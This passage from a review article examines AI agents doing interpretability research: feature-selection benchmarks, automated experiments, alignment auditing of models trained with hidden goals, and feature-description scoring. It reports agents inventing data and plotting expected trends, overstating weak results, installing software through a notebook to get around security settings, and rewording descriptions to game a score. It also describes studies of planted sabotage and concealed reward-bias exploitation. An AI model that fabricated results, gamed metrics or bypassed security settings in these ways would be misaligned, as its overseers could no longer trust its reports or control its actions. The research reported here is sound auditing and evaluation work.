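For the third score, the team steered the model with the feature while it answered 20 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain gravity to a ten-year-old." GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expressed the concept. If T is the average rating, then

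Steering = 100 × max(0, (T(steered) − max(T(unsteered), T(random))) / 4)

The random control steers the model with an arbitrary direction of the same length. The overall score is the average of the three.

| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall | Texts written per task | Features tested per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 | – | – |
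| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 | 78 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 | 51 | 14 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 | 62 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 62.57 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 | 83 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 | 115 | 20 |
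| GPT-5.5 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 54.34 | 51 | 23 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 | 33 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 | 88 | 22 |

The best agents came close to the reference on selectivity, which they could measure with their own test texts. On steering, even Grok 4.6 reached only a little over half the reference score. The agents had no steering tool, so they had to choose a feature without seeing what it does to the model's output.

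More searching did not by itself lead to better choices. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about three times as many texts as Kimi K3 but finished seventh. Claude Opus 5 tested almost six times as many features as Claude Sonnet 5, but their overall scores were nearly equal.

### Good controls, wrong conclusions

In one attempt at the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a short passage about a morning trip to the bakery and translated it into Spanish and English. This was a sound design because the three versions differed only in language. The feature it submitted had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese passage, 1.19 on the Spanish one and 4.50 on the English one. The agent chose this feature even though the higher activation on English, its own control, had shown that the feature was wrong. Steering with the feature produced no Portuguese.

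Kimi K3 used the same kind of contrast with a passage about a market. The feature it accepted scored 26.33 on the Portuguese text, 1.80 on the Spanish and 0 on the English, and was the reference feature. The two agents differed in which feature they accepted after seeing the measurements.

GLM-5.2 made a subtler mistake in a task about descriptions of medical symptoms. It wrote a control text that described a patient's job, family and habits but no symptoms. The feature it preferred activated at 70.25 on this text, but GLM-5.2 dismissed the activation as negligible in its report. The feature apparently detects the format of a patient record. When the team steered Gemma with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, Gemma described itself as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

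A simple script could have caught the Portuguese mistake by rejecting any feature that responds more to a control than to the target. The medical case takes more judgment, because someone has to decide how strong a response to a near miss is acceptable.

The agents also sometimes failed after finding the reference feature. Claude Opus 5 directly tested the reference in at least 27 of its 60 investigations and then submitted something else. Claude Sonnet 5 did so nine times, and in another 21 investigations it never tested the reference even though the feature appeared in its search results.

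In other fields, agents can instead be worse at designing experiments than at interpreting the results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) asked ten agents to work out which of 20 mechanisms governs a chemical reaction, using five rounds of simulated experiments. The weaker agents often updated their beliefs correctly and could say how the mechanisms differ, but were less reliable at designing experiments to reveal those differences. One likely reason for the contrast with interpretability is that software gave these agents a measure of how well every mechanism fitted the data after each round, so they had less to interpret. Kuroki and colleagues treat their finding about design as tentative because ratings by human chemists supported it less consistently. Design can go wrong in interpretability too. HYVE's validation plans often tested only part of a hypothesis.

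### How much the benchmark shows

The expert reference is not a fully neutral standard. Tan and colleagues checked the reference features on the same texts they later used for scoring, which favors the references on selectivity. Each task also has only one reference, so an agent can lose points for choosing an arguably better feature.

The Portuguese reference, for example, responds at 33.67 to an English passage about the Portuguese language, but only at 20.96 to a passage written in Portuguese. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature responds at 0 and 7.04, so it better separates text in Portuguese from text about Portuguese, which is the contrast that matters. It also steers slightly better, scoring 88.75 against 85.00. But because its activations are weak, its Rank score is about 4 and its overall score is 64, compared with 95 overall for the reference.

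On real estate listings, the feature that agents chose most often scored 90 for steering, against 39 for the reference. But it made 32.5% of the outputs incoherent or otherwise unusable, which the steering score does not penalize.

The steering scores also come from a single judge, GPT-4o. It received the answers in shuffled order, without labels showing which had been steered, which guards against some bias. Some of its ratings are still hard to defend. One answer to an arithmetic question was almost entirely in Portuguese but got only 2 out of 4 for expressing Portuguese, perhaps because the explanation was muddled. Human ratings would have shown how common such errors are.

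All the results come from two layers of a single model, and the agents were always given the concept to look for. Nobody appears to have published results for models released after the original ten configurations, so it is also unclear how newer agents would do. Tan and colleagues could compare only four models with a general index of AI ability, which is too few to extrapolate from. Among those four, selectivity followed the index exactly, but steering followed it only weakly.

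A steering tool might help more than a stronger model. Agents often chose different features when they repeated a task, and some of these steered much better than others. Always keeping the best of Grok 4.6's three choices would raise its average steering score from 31.47 to 46.00, closing more than half the gap to the reference. The agent had already found these better features but had no experiment to identify them.

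## Can agents run the experiments and complete an investigation?

Once a researcher has a hypothesis and a set of stimuli, running the experiment is mostly programming. The code loads the model onto a GPU and attaches hooks, short functions that save or overwrite the activations of a chosen part of the network. It then repeats the same measurement for every layer, head, position or steering strength of interest and plots the results. For example, a short loop can do all 216,000 model runs needed to patch each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at 15 positions in 100 sentence pairs.

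Most of this work is routine because errors are easy to recognize. If a hook overwrites an activation with a copy of itself, the output should not change. If it replaces everything that passes between two layers with the values from another sentence, the model should answer as it would for that sentence. An agent can run these checks and fix the code until they pass. Faulty code is still a problem for some models (almost half of GPT-5.4's code calls failed in HYVE), but the harder part is making a few decisions that these checks can't settle, such as how strongly to steer and when to stop.

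### An agent with a notebook

*You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes what Goodfire, an interpretability company, learned from several months of using agents, including one called Scribe. In an early test, the researchers gave Scribe an SAE for Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text, along with example code for loading the model and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. They asked Scribe for "interesting SAE features" related to known biology.

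One of the features Scribe reported, number 2812, responds to DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found this feature and included it in their paper on Evo 2, so the agent had carried out a whole search and picked out something that experts also considered worth reporting. This is only one success, and Goodfire doesn't report how often such open-ended requests produced nothing useful.

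Goodfire's main practical lesson was to give agents a live notebook, a program that runs code in separate blocks and keeps everything in memory between them. Most coding agents write a script and run it from the beginning each time. If the script spends several minutes loading a model and then hits a trivial error, the agent has to load the model again. In a notebook, it only has to fix and rerun one block. The notebook also sends plots back to the agent as images and keeps the code, results and comments in one file. An unwelcome side effect was that agents blocked by security settings from installing software in the usual way found they could install it through the notebook.

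The more serious failures concerned the results. When a bug or a missing dataset blocked the work, agents sometimes generated artificial data and plotted the trend they expected to see. They also overstated weak results, for example by calling a classifier's F1 score of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, "meaningful signal", or by highlighting the one input in a hundred that worked. And they treated results caused by bugs as breakthroughs, even when a result such as 100% accuracy should have made them look for a mistake.

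Goodfire traces these failures to the lack of a clear test of success. An agent writing software can run a test suite and keep working until every test passes. In research, a negative result may mean that the hypothesis is false, that the code has a bug, or that the agent should try another method, and researchers learn to tell these apart mostly from experience. As a partial remedy, Goodfire had a second model review the work. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

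Goodfire expected many of these failures to disappear as models improved. The clearest evidence on whether they have comes from a system with built-in review.

### From hypothesis to verified result

Mechanist, the system that found separate attention heads for beliefs and facts in Pythia-1B, also designs and runs its own experiments. Wang and colleagues, who released it in August 2026, divide the work among four agents:

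1. **Hypothesis.** The first agent turns a user's request into a specific hypothesis, drawing on the database of earlier studies.
2. **Experiment.** The second chooses the data, models, method and measurements. It runs a small trial before the full experiment.
3. **Verification.** The third checks that the reported results trace back to completed runs. If they support the hypothesis, it tests whether the conclusion survives a change of method, dataset or model.
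4. **Iteration.** The fourth combines this assessment with a separate review by GPT-5.4 and decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. The cycle continues until the conclusion holds or the budget for revisions runs out.

The experiment agent works from a library of 32 methods, including activation patching, SAEs and steering. Each comes with working code, instructions, a list of common failures and suggestions for what to try next. A new researcher would normally learn much of this from colleagues.

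The system's most striking result concerns subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's seemingly unrelated output. Mechanist trained a teacher to give unsafe laboratory advice, collected its answers to safety questions, and kept only those that GPT-4o judged safe. A student trained on these answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% for the same model without this training and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

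This could matter for any developer who screens training data by its content, but the student may simply have learned from careless advice that the filter missed. For example, one answer that passed the filter recommends storing used needles "in containers" without mentioning that these must be puncture-proof. The paper also names Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher in one place and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in another. It matters which is correct because teacher and student start from the same model in the standard version of the experiment.

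Another result is easier to interpret. Mechanist was asked to make Evo 2 generate DNA for proteins with more alpha helices (a common coiled structure), so it found a matching SAE feature and steered with it. Across 900 sequences, the average predicted helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering with a random feature left it at 43.2%. Mechanist also tested different steering strengths. Stronger steering kept raising the helix content, but past a certain point far fewer sequences could still code for a protein, so Mechanist chose the strongest setting before that decline. A simple code check can't settle some decisions, including which steering strength to use, but here it was enough to measure both helix content and how many sequences could still code for a protein across a range of strengths.

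To measure reliability, Wang and colleagues tested whether three systems could reproduce findings from 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system received only the claim, without access to the paper or its code. Three human experts graded the work. Mechanist scored 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores were about 9% to 13% higher than those of Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and 31% to 38% higher than those of AI Scientist, an earlier research agent. Two language models that graded the same work also ranked Mechanist first, but by smaller margins.

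AI Scientist often used up its budget on the routine work of dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts. Claude Code handled these problems better, but in one experiment it replaced the required steering method with a more common one. It also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data.

These scores suggest that agents have improved since Goodfire's account. The grading penalized invented results, numbers without a source and the silent use of smaller datasets, so an agent that often did these things is very unlikely to have scored around 90% for execution. Goodfire published no failure rates, however, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The test also did not properly check for Scribe's greatest weakness, its tendency to report success. All 16 claims were published findings, so an agent with this tendency would usually have been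 right. Including a few false claims would have shown whether the agents can report that an experiment failed.

People still set Mechanist's research goal and the criteria for success, and they can redirect it at any stage. The system can run without them, but its developers recommend using it as a "co-scientist" because human involvement makes the findings more reliable.

### Finding a behavior that researchers planted

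In a reproduction, the agent knows what it is supposed to find. An auditing game is closer to an open investigation. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or behavior, and an auditor has to discover it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the whole investigation and compare the auditor's success with and without a particular tool.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that audit models. An investigator agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Working alone, it found the target's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many copies run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. A second agent wrote tests for a behavior that researchers had specified, and 88% of its attempts produced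 a test that distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. A third held hundreds of conversations with each target and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the suspicious transcripts.

Anthropic considered interpretability tools and the search of training data essential to the investigator's success. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same game, makes the tools' contribution look less impressive. The paper explains that Anthropic created the hidden goal by first training the target on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training then taught the target to exploit most of these biases and conceal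 this. To win, an auditor had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting such biases.

The 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but failed with an SAE that was not. The successful SAE may have been an indirect way to search the training data for incriminating passages. An auditor of a real model would not know which documents to include in the SAE's training data.

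Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that reconstructs the activation from the description. As with an SAE, training penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, which rewards descriptions that preserve the information in the activation. The descriptions can still contain false details, so the team relies more on themes that recur at several positions in the text.

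With this tool, auditing agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could identify the hidden goal without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool to the response, and found descriptions that linked the behavior to "known reward model biases". SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help the agents.

This is the best evidence that an internal tool can make an agent's investigation more successful, but the conditions favored the tool. The team placed it at a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias, and versions trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. When agents could search only the collection that contained the invented documents, ordinary text search worked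 well and the new tool added nothing.

### Fifty-six targets instead of one

A single test model can't show whether a tool works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There are four versions for each behavior. Each version learned the behavior from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess, in either a milder or a stricter form.

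The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most setups it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every target and tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Successful audits |
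|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The target has to continue an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads test conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
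| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations toward honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a helper model to write many varied prompts and return all the target's responses, without looking inside the network. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator used them poorly. For example, it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

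Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on targets that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessions. On targets with the stricter training, they lowered success by almost 4 percentage points. SAEs made little difference for any type of target.

One of the SAE's successes shows that a useful tool may still be unnecessary. Using chat, the investigator found one target's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. With the SAE, the investigator saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 audits. But prefilling and text completion with the helper model each revealed it in 15 of 16.

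Sometimes the tool supplied good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". A stronger investigator might narrow this gap, so the results for Haiku 4.5 don't establish a limit on what newer agents can do with the same tools.

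People working with agents can identify models that sabotage openly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models they had trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms about two harmless models. The result provides little evidence about whether this approach would catch a model that conceals its sabotage.

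### When questioning the model is enough

Auditing games can overstate how well questioning works, because models readily disclose some planted behaviors when questioned. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how readily test models stated their planted bias. This tendency correlated at 0.79 with an agent's success at finding the bias without internal tools. A high success rate may therefore mostly reflect how readily the target states its bias, rather than the agent's skill.

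*Pando* (2026) separates the two by controlling how the target model explains its decisions. It uses 720 models, each trained to make decisions by a randomly chosen set of rules. Some explain their decisions truthfully, some give no explanation and some give a false one. When explanations were truthful, questioning the model predicted its decisions at least as well as any internal method. When they were missing or false, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, was more useful. Internal tools may therefore matter most for models that don't explain themselves truthfully, which are the ones safety researchers worry about most.

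All these models were specially trained to behave as they did. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether internal tools help with behaviors that nobody planted, such as Gemma's mistake about the randomNum function. For each behavior, their investigating agent measured the effects of 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, such as renaming the function's parameters, which produced a set of edits with known effects.

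The team then gave another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and one proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as effective if it had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it had changed it by at most 15. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also call one of three tools up to five times: an SAE, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

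None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both models under study, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help either.

The agents did pay attention to the tools. In the randomNum case, the natural language autoencoder's output said that the model was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent predict that renaming the parameters would fix the error. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which canceled out the gains. The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behavior, but these were already visible in the conversation, and the tools rarely linked them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for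 only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games because training a model to have a secret often leaves a concept in its activations that is unrelated to the conversation. An agent can then look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary behavior is usually something in the prompt itself, so nothing stands out.

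The study tested only tools that read activations. The team excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against causal experiments like the one HYVE used to correct a wrong hypothesis about a head in Llama-3-8B. The behaviors were also fairly simple, and internal tools may be more informative about complex ones.

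For ordinary behaviors, though, the cheapest useful experiment often needs no access to the network's internals. A complete investigation by prompt editing costs about $1 to $2, and the team ran thousands of them. An agent that extracts and labels activations just as quickly may reveal nothing more than these edits do. Faster experiments on internals are more valuable when prompt edits can't settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so.

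Anthropic already uses such tools for questions of this kind in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these case studies don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could have inferred from the transcript alone. They recommend reporting the two separately and treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

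## Can agents read the results correctly?

An agent can run a sound experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion, as Claude Opus 5 did when it chose a "Portuguese" feature that had responded more strongly to English. Reading results means using measurements to describe what a part of the network does. Researchers have automated this work most fully for features, because an SAE can have more than 100,000 of them and each needs a label.

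The standard method has three stages:

1. Software runs the network on a large body of text and records where each feature activates.
2. A language model, the explainer, sees some of the activating texts with the relevant tokens marked, and describes what they have in common.
3. Another model, the scorer, sees only the description and some new texts, and predicts where the feature activates. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the description's score.

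Nobody knows the correct descriptions of the features in an ordinary network, so researchers have to rely on the score to compare explainers and SAEs. An agent can also use the score to decide when a description is good enough.

### From single neurons to Delphi

The method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some test texts. The simulation score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans did.

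A description can also score well without capturing what a neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence.

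In 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Delphi, a software library that applies the method to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced most of the simulation with tests that need less compute. For the detection score, the scorer reads a whole text and decides whether the feature activates anywhere in it. For the fuzzing score, it reads a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Random guessing gets about 50% on either test. For the embedding score, a small model turns the description and the texts into lists of numbers, and software checks whether the activating texts are more similar to the description than the other texts.

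Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding, so the scores partly track what people consider a good description. Descriptions based only on texts with the strongest activations were specific but failed on weaker ones, while descriptions based on texts from the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful.

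### Delphi, an agent and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked in the fall 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research, examined Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B. They required a description to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 failed, in four ways:

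- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input texts, although the feature was better explained by its effect on the model's output. One such feature anticipates words related to applications.
- Two were factually wrong. One described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it actually responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for a pattern that a person described in 14.

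They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write test texts, look at weak activations as well as strong ones, steer the model, save notes and score its own descriptions. It corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

For comparison, human interpretability researchers wrote descriptions using Neuronpedia, prompt tests and steering. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score all three sets of descriptions on 27 features.

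| Source of the descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent did no better than Delphi, and the human experts did much worse than both. The study's summary overstates the experts' deficit because it compares their detection score alone, 58%, with the agent's and Delphi's averages across all three scores. The experts were 16 points behind Delphi on the average of all three scores and 27 points behind on detection alone.

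One of the features responds to "so far". Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human description was that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This description scored 59%, although it includes everything in Delphi's.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that such details make a description harder for the scorer to apply. The experts had also looked at the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest ones, so they added exceptions and extra cases. The study doesn't report which mistakes the scorer made on "so far", but the scorer may have accepted texts merely because they contained "so" or "to", which are among the most common words in English. The extra phrases "thus far" and "to date" are unlikely to have lowered the score by 38 points by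 themselves, even if they were wrong, because they are rare in ordinary text.

### Three explanations for the experts' low scores

The experts may have written worse descriptions. The evidence that theirs were better comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria and manual tests, and the experts wrote theirs to meet those criteria. But other studies make it unlikely that people are much worse than models at this task. Human descriptions beat GPT-4's in 2023, and Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same as human ones.

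People are also good at recognizing what a feature responds to. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a test with no feature descriptions. The reader sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick out the fifth. They took the test themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They mostly found the features easier to interpret than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This is evidence that the experts did see the patterns, though recognizing a pattern isn't the same as describing it.

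Another possibility is that the scores favor simple descriptions. The experts fell far behind only on detection and fuzzing, where a language model has to apply the description as a rule. On the embedding score, which involves no such step, they were less than two points behind. This is weak evidence that the descriptions were equally good, because the embedding score tracks human ratings least well. Stronger evidence comes from one feature whose human description scored 30.5% for detection and 26.5% for fuzzing. A useless description should score about 50%, so the scorer must have taken some information from this one and applied it backward. Parkhamchuk and Payne found this description accurate when they tested it by hand.

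*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reworded descriptions and measured how much of the variation in scores still came from differences between features. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, detection reached 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models tested, so wording alone usually has little effect on detection scores. Fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27. But adding exceptions and extra cases changes a description more than rewording does, so the detection result doesn't rule out that the scorer handles complicated descriptions badly.

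Some features may have no clear meaning to describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 features by how much of their total activation comes from a single token. The table shows average scores, with the best of the three methods in the last column.

| Share from the commonest token | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
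| 20% to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Less than 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

The best scores fall as features become more diffuse, which suggests that the features themselves limit how well any description can score. Paulo and Belrose also scored below 30% on one feature in seven. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent reports several meanings when it can't settle on one. For one feature, the descriptions "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" did about equally well.

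However, the experts trailed Delphi by the most, 19.5 points, on the features with the simplest patterns, so messy features don't explain why they did worse. The limit may not be fixed either. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents that refine their explanations through targeted experiments reach 7.7% greater prediction accuracy on difficult features than existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism.

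Most likely, diffuse features lower everyone's scores, and the scorer's trouble with complicated descriptions causes most of the experts' deficit. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only 27 features and one scoring model. A better test would give people the three sets of descriptions and measure which set helps them predict activations most accurately.

### When an agent works for the score

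Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could check its score during an investigation, and it learned to prioritize raising it. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then rephrased its description 45 times for a gain of 2%, without collecting any new evidence. Even that gain may not be real, because if scores vary a little with wording, the highest of 45 will tend to exceed the first even when no description is more accurate than the first.

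The agent also rarely used steering, the tool it most needed for features that are better explained by their output, because what it learned that way did not raise its detection or fuzzing score. On the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the expert who identified this effect scored 55% for detection, while Delphi's description of the input texts scored 85.5%. An agent that worked out and reported the feature's role would therefore have scored lower than one that described the input texts. Similarly, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can run steering tests but by default leaves them out when it ranks hypotheses.

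The developers also contributed to the problem. As they revised the agent's instructions to improve its results, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. In several runs, the agent found a correct explanation partway through but kept refining it and submitted a worse one.

A high score may not require a description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In texts that activate the feature, Neuronpedia's software marks the tokens on which the feature is strongly active, an average of 1.9 per text. In texts where the feature is inactive, the software marks random tokens, the same number in every such text within a test and an average of 3.6 across the tests.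 A reader who knows that number can ignore the words and answer "no" to every text with exactly that many marks and "yes" to the rest.

This rule got 96.9% right, averaged over the two kinds of text, while the language models that read the descriptions got 83.8%. A version that had to infer the number from the marks still got 90.5%. The language models don't seem to depend on this shortcut, since the score of Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed when Chen removed the clue. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. The shortcut can't explain the experts' deficit, because it would help every description equally. But because the shortcut exists, a fuzzing score of 84% is not, by itself, good evidence that a description is right.

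In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing from text. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those from trained transformers. Random transformers still respond to particular tokens, and a description of such a response can be accurate without revealing anything learned from text.

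The risk grows when developers train a model on the score. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) trained an explainer to prefer descriptions that lead another model to write strongly activating texts. For one feature, Neuronpedia's description mentioned web development and programming instructions, and a text based on it produced no activation. The trained explainer's description named the Dart programming language and some of its software libraries, and a text based on it produced an activation of 135.5. The explainer also did better on most of the other measures in the study. But the training score counts only the strongest activation among the texts written from a description, so it can't show whether the description leaves out other kinds of text that activate the feature.

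### Better scoring rules

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to make it harder to score well without understanding the feature. Chen recommends reporting the best result that a rule can achieve without the description, and testing each description against one from a different feature. In one such test, which removed clues about where activations occur, a commercial model's predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.33 when it had the right description and at 0.01 when it had the wrong one. Although 0.33 is low, it is better evidence of understanding than many higher scores, because the correlation almost disappeared when the description was wrong.

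Van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking how stable a score is before drawing conclusions from it. When they drew a new random sample of texts, average scores usually changed little, but under most of their measures, the new ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the old ten hardly more than they would by chance. The averages in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison are therefore probably more reliable than its scores for individual features.

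Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that averages usually count every feature equally. They measure a feature's dominance on an input x as its share of all feature activation:

dominance of feature i = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and the sum runs over all features. In the SAEs studied, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, though each SAE had thousands of features. The most dominant features were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An SAE can therefore get a good average score even when the features that matter most for an analysis are badly described.

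A description can also fit the texts known to activate a feature but wrongly cover similar texts that don't activate it. Detection usually reveals the opposite failure. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this by generating new texts that resemble the known ones. Most features did well, contrary to Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary of the paper. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts.

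Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. The autoencoders are therefore scored on how well the activation can be reconstructed from the description. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this score doesn't force the description to be faithful. The paper instead checks whether each claim in the description is true of the activation and whether the reconstruction depends on it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores usefulness, invented content and writing quality separately.

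The most direct way to address the neglect of steering is to include its results in the score. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that has to explain what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output and how the two are connected. For example, a feature may activate on words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely", so "cat feature" and "cuteness feature" would each be an incomplete description.

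The score for the input description uses texts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates it and B the share of near misses that doesn't, then

Input score = 2AB / (A + B)

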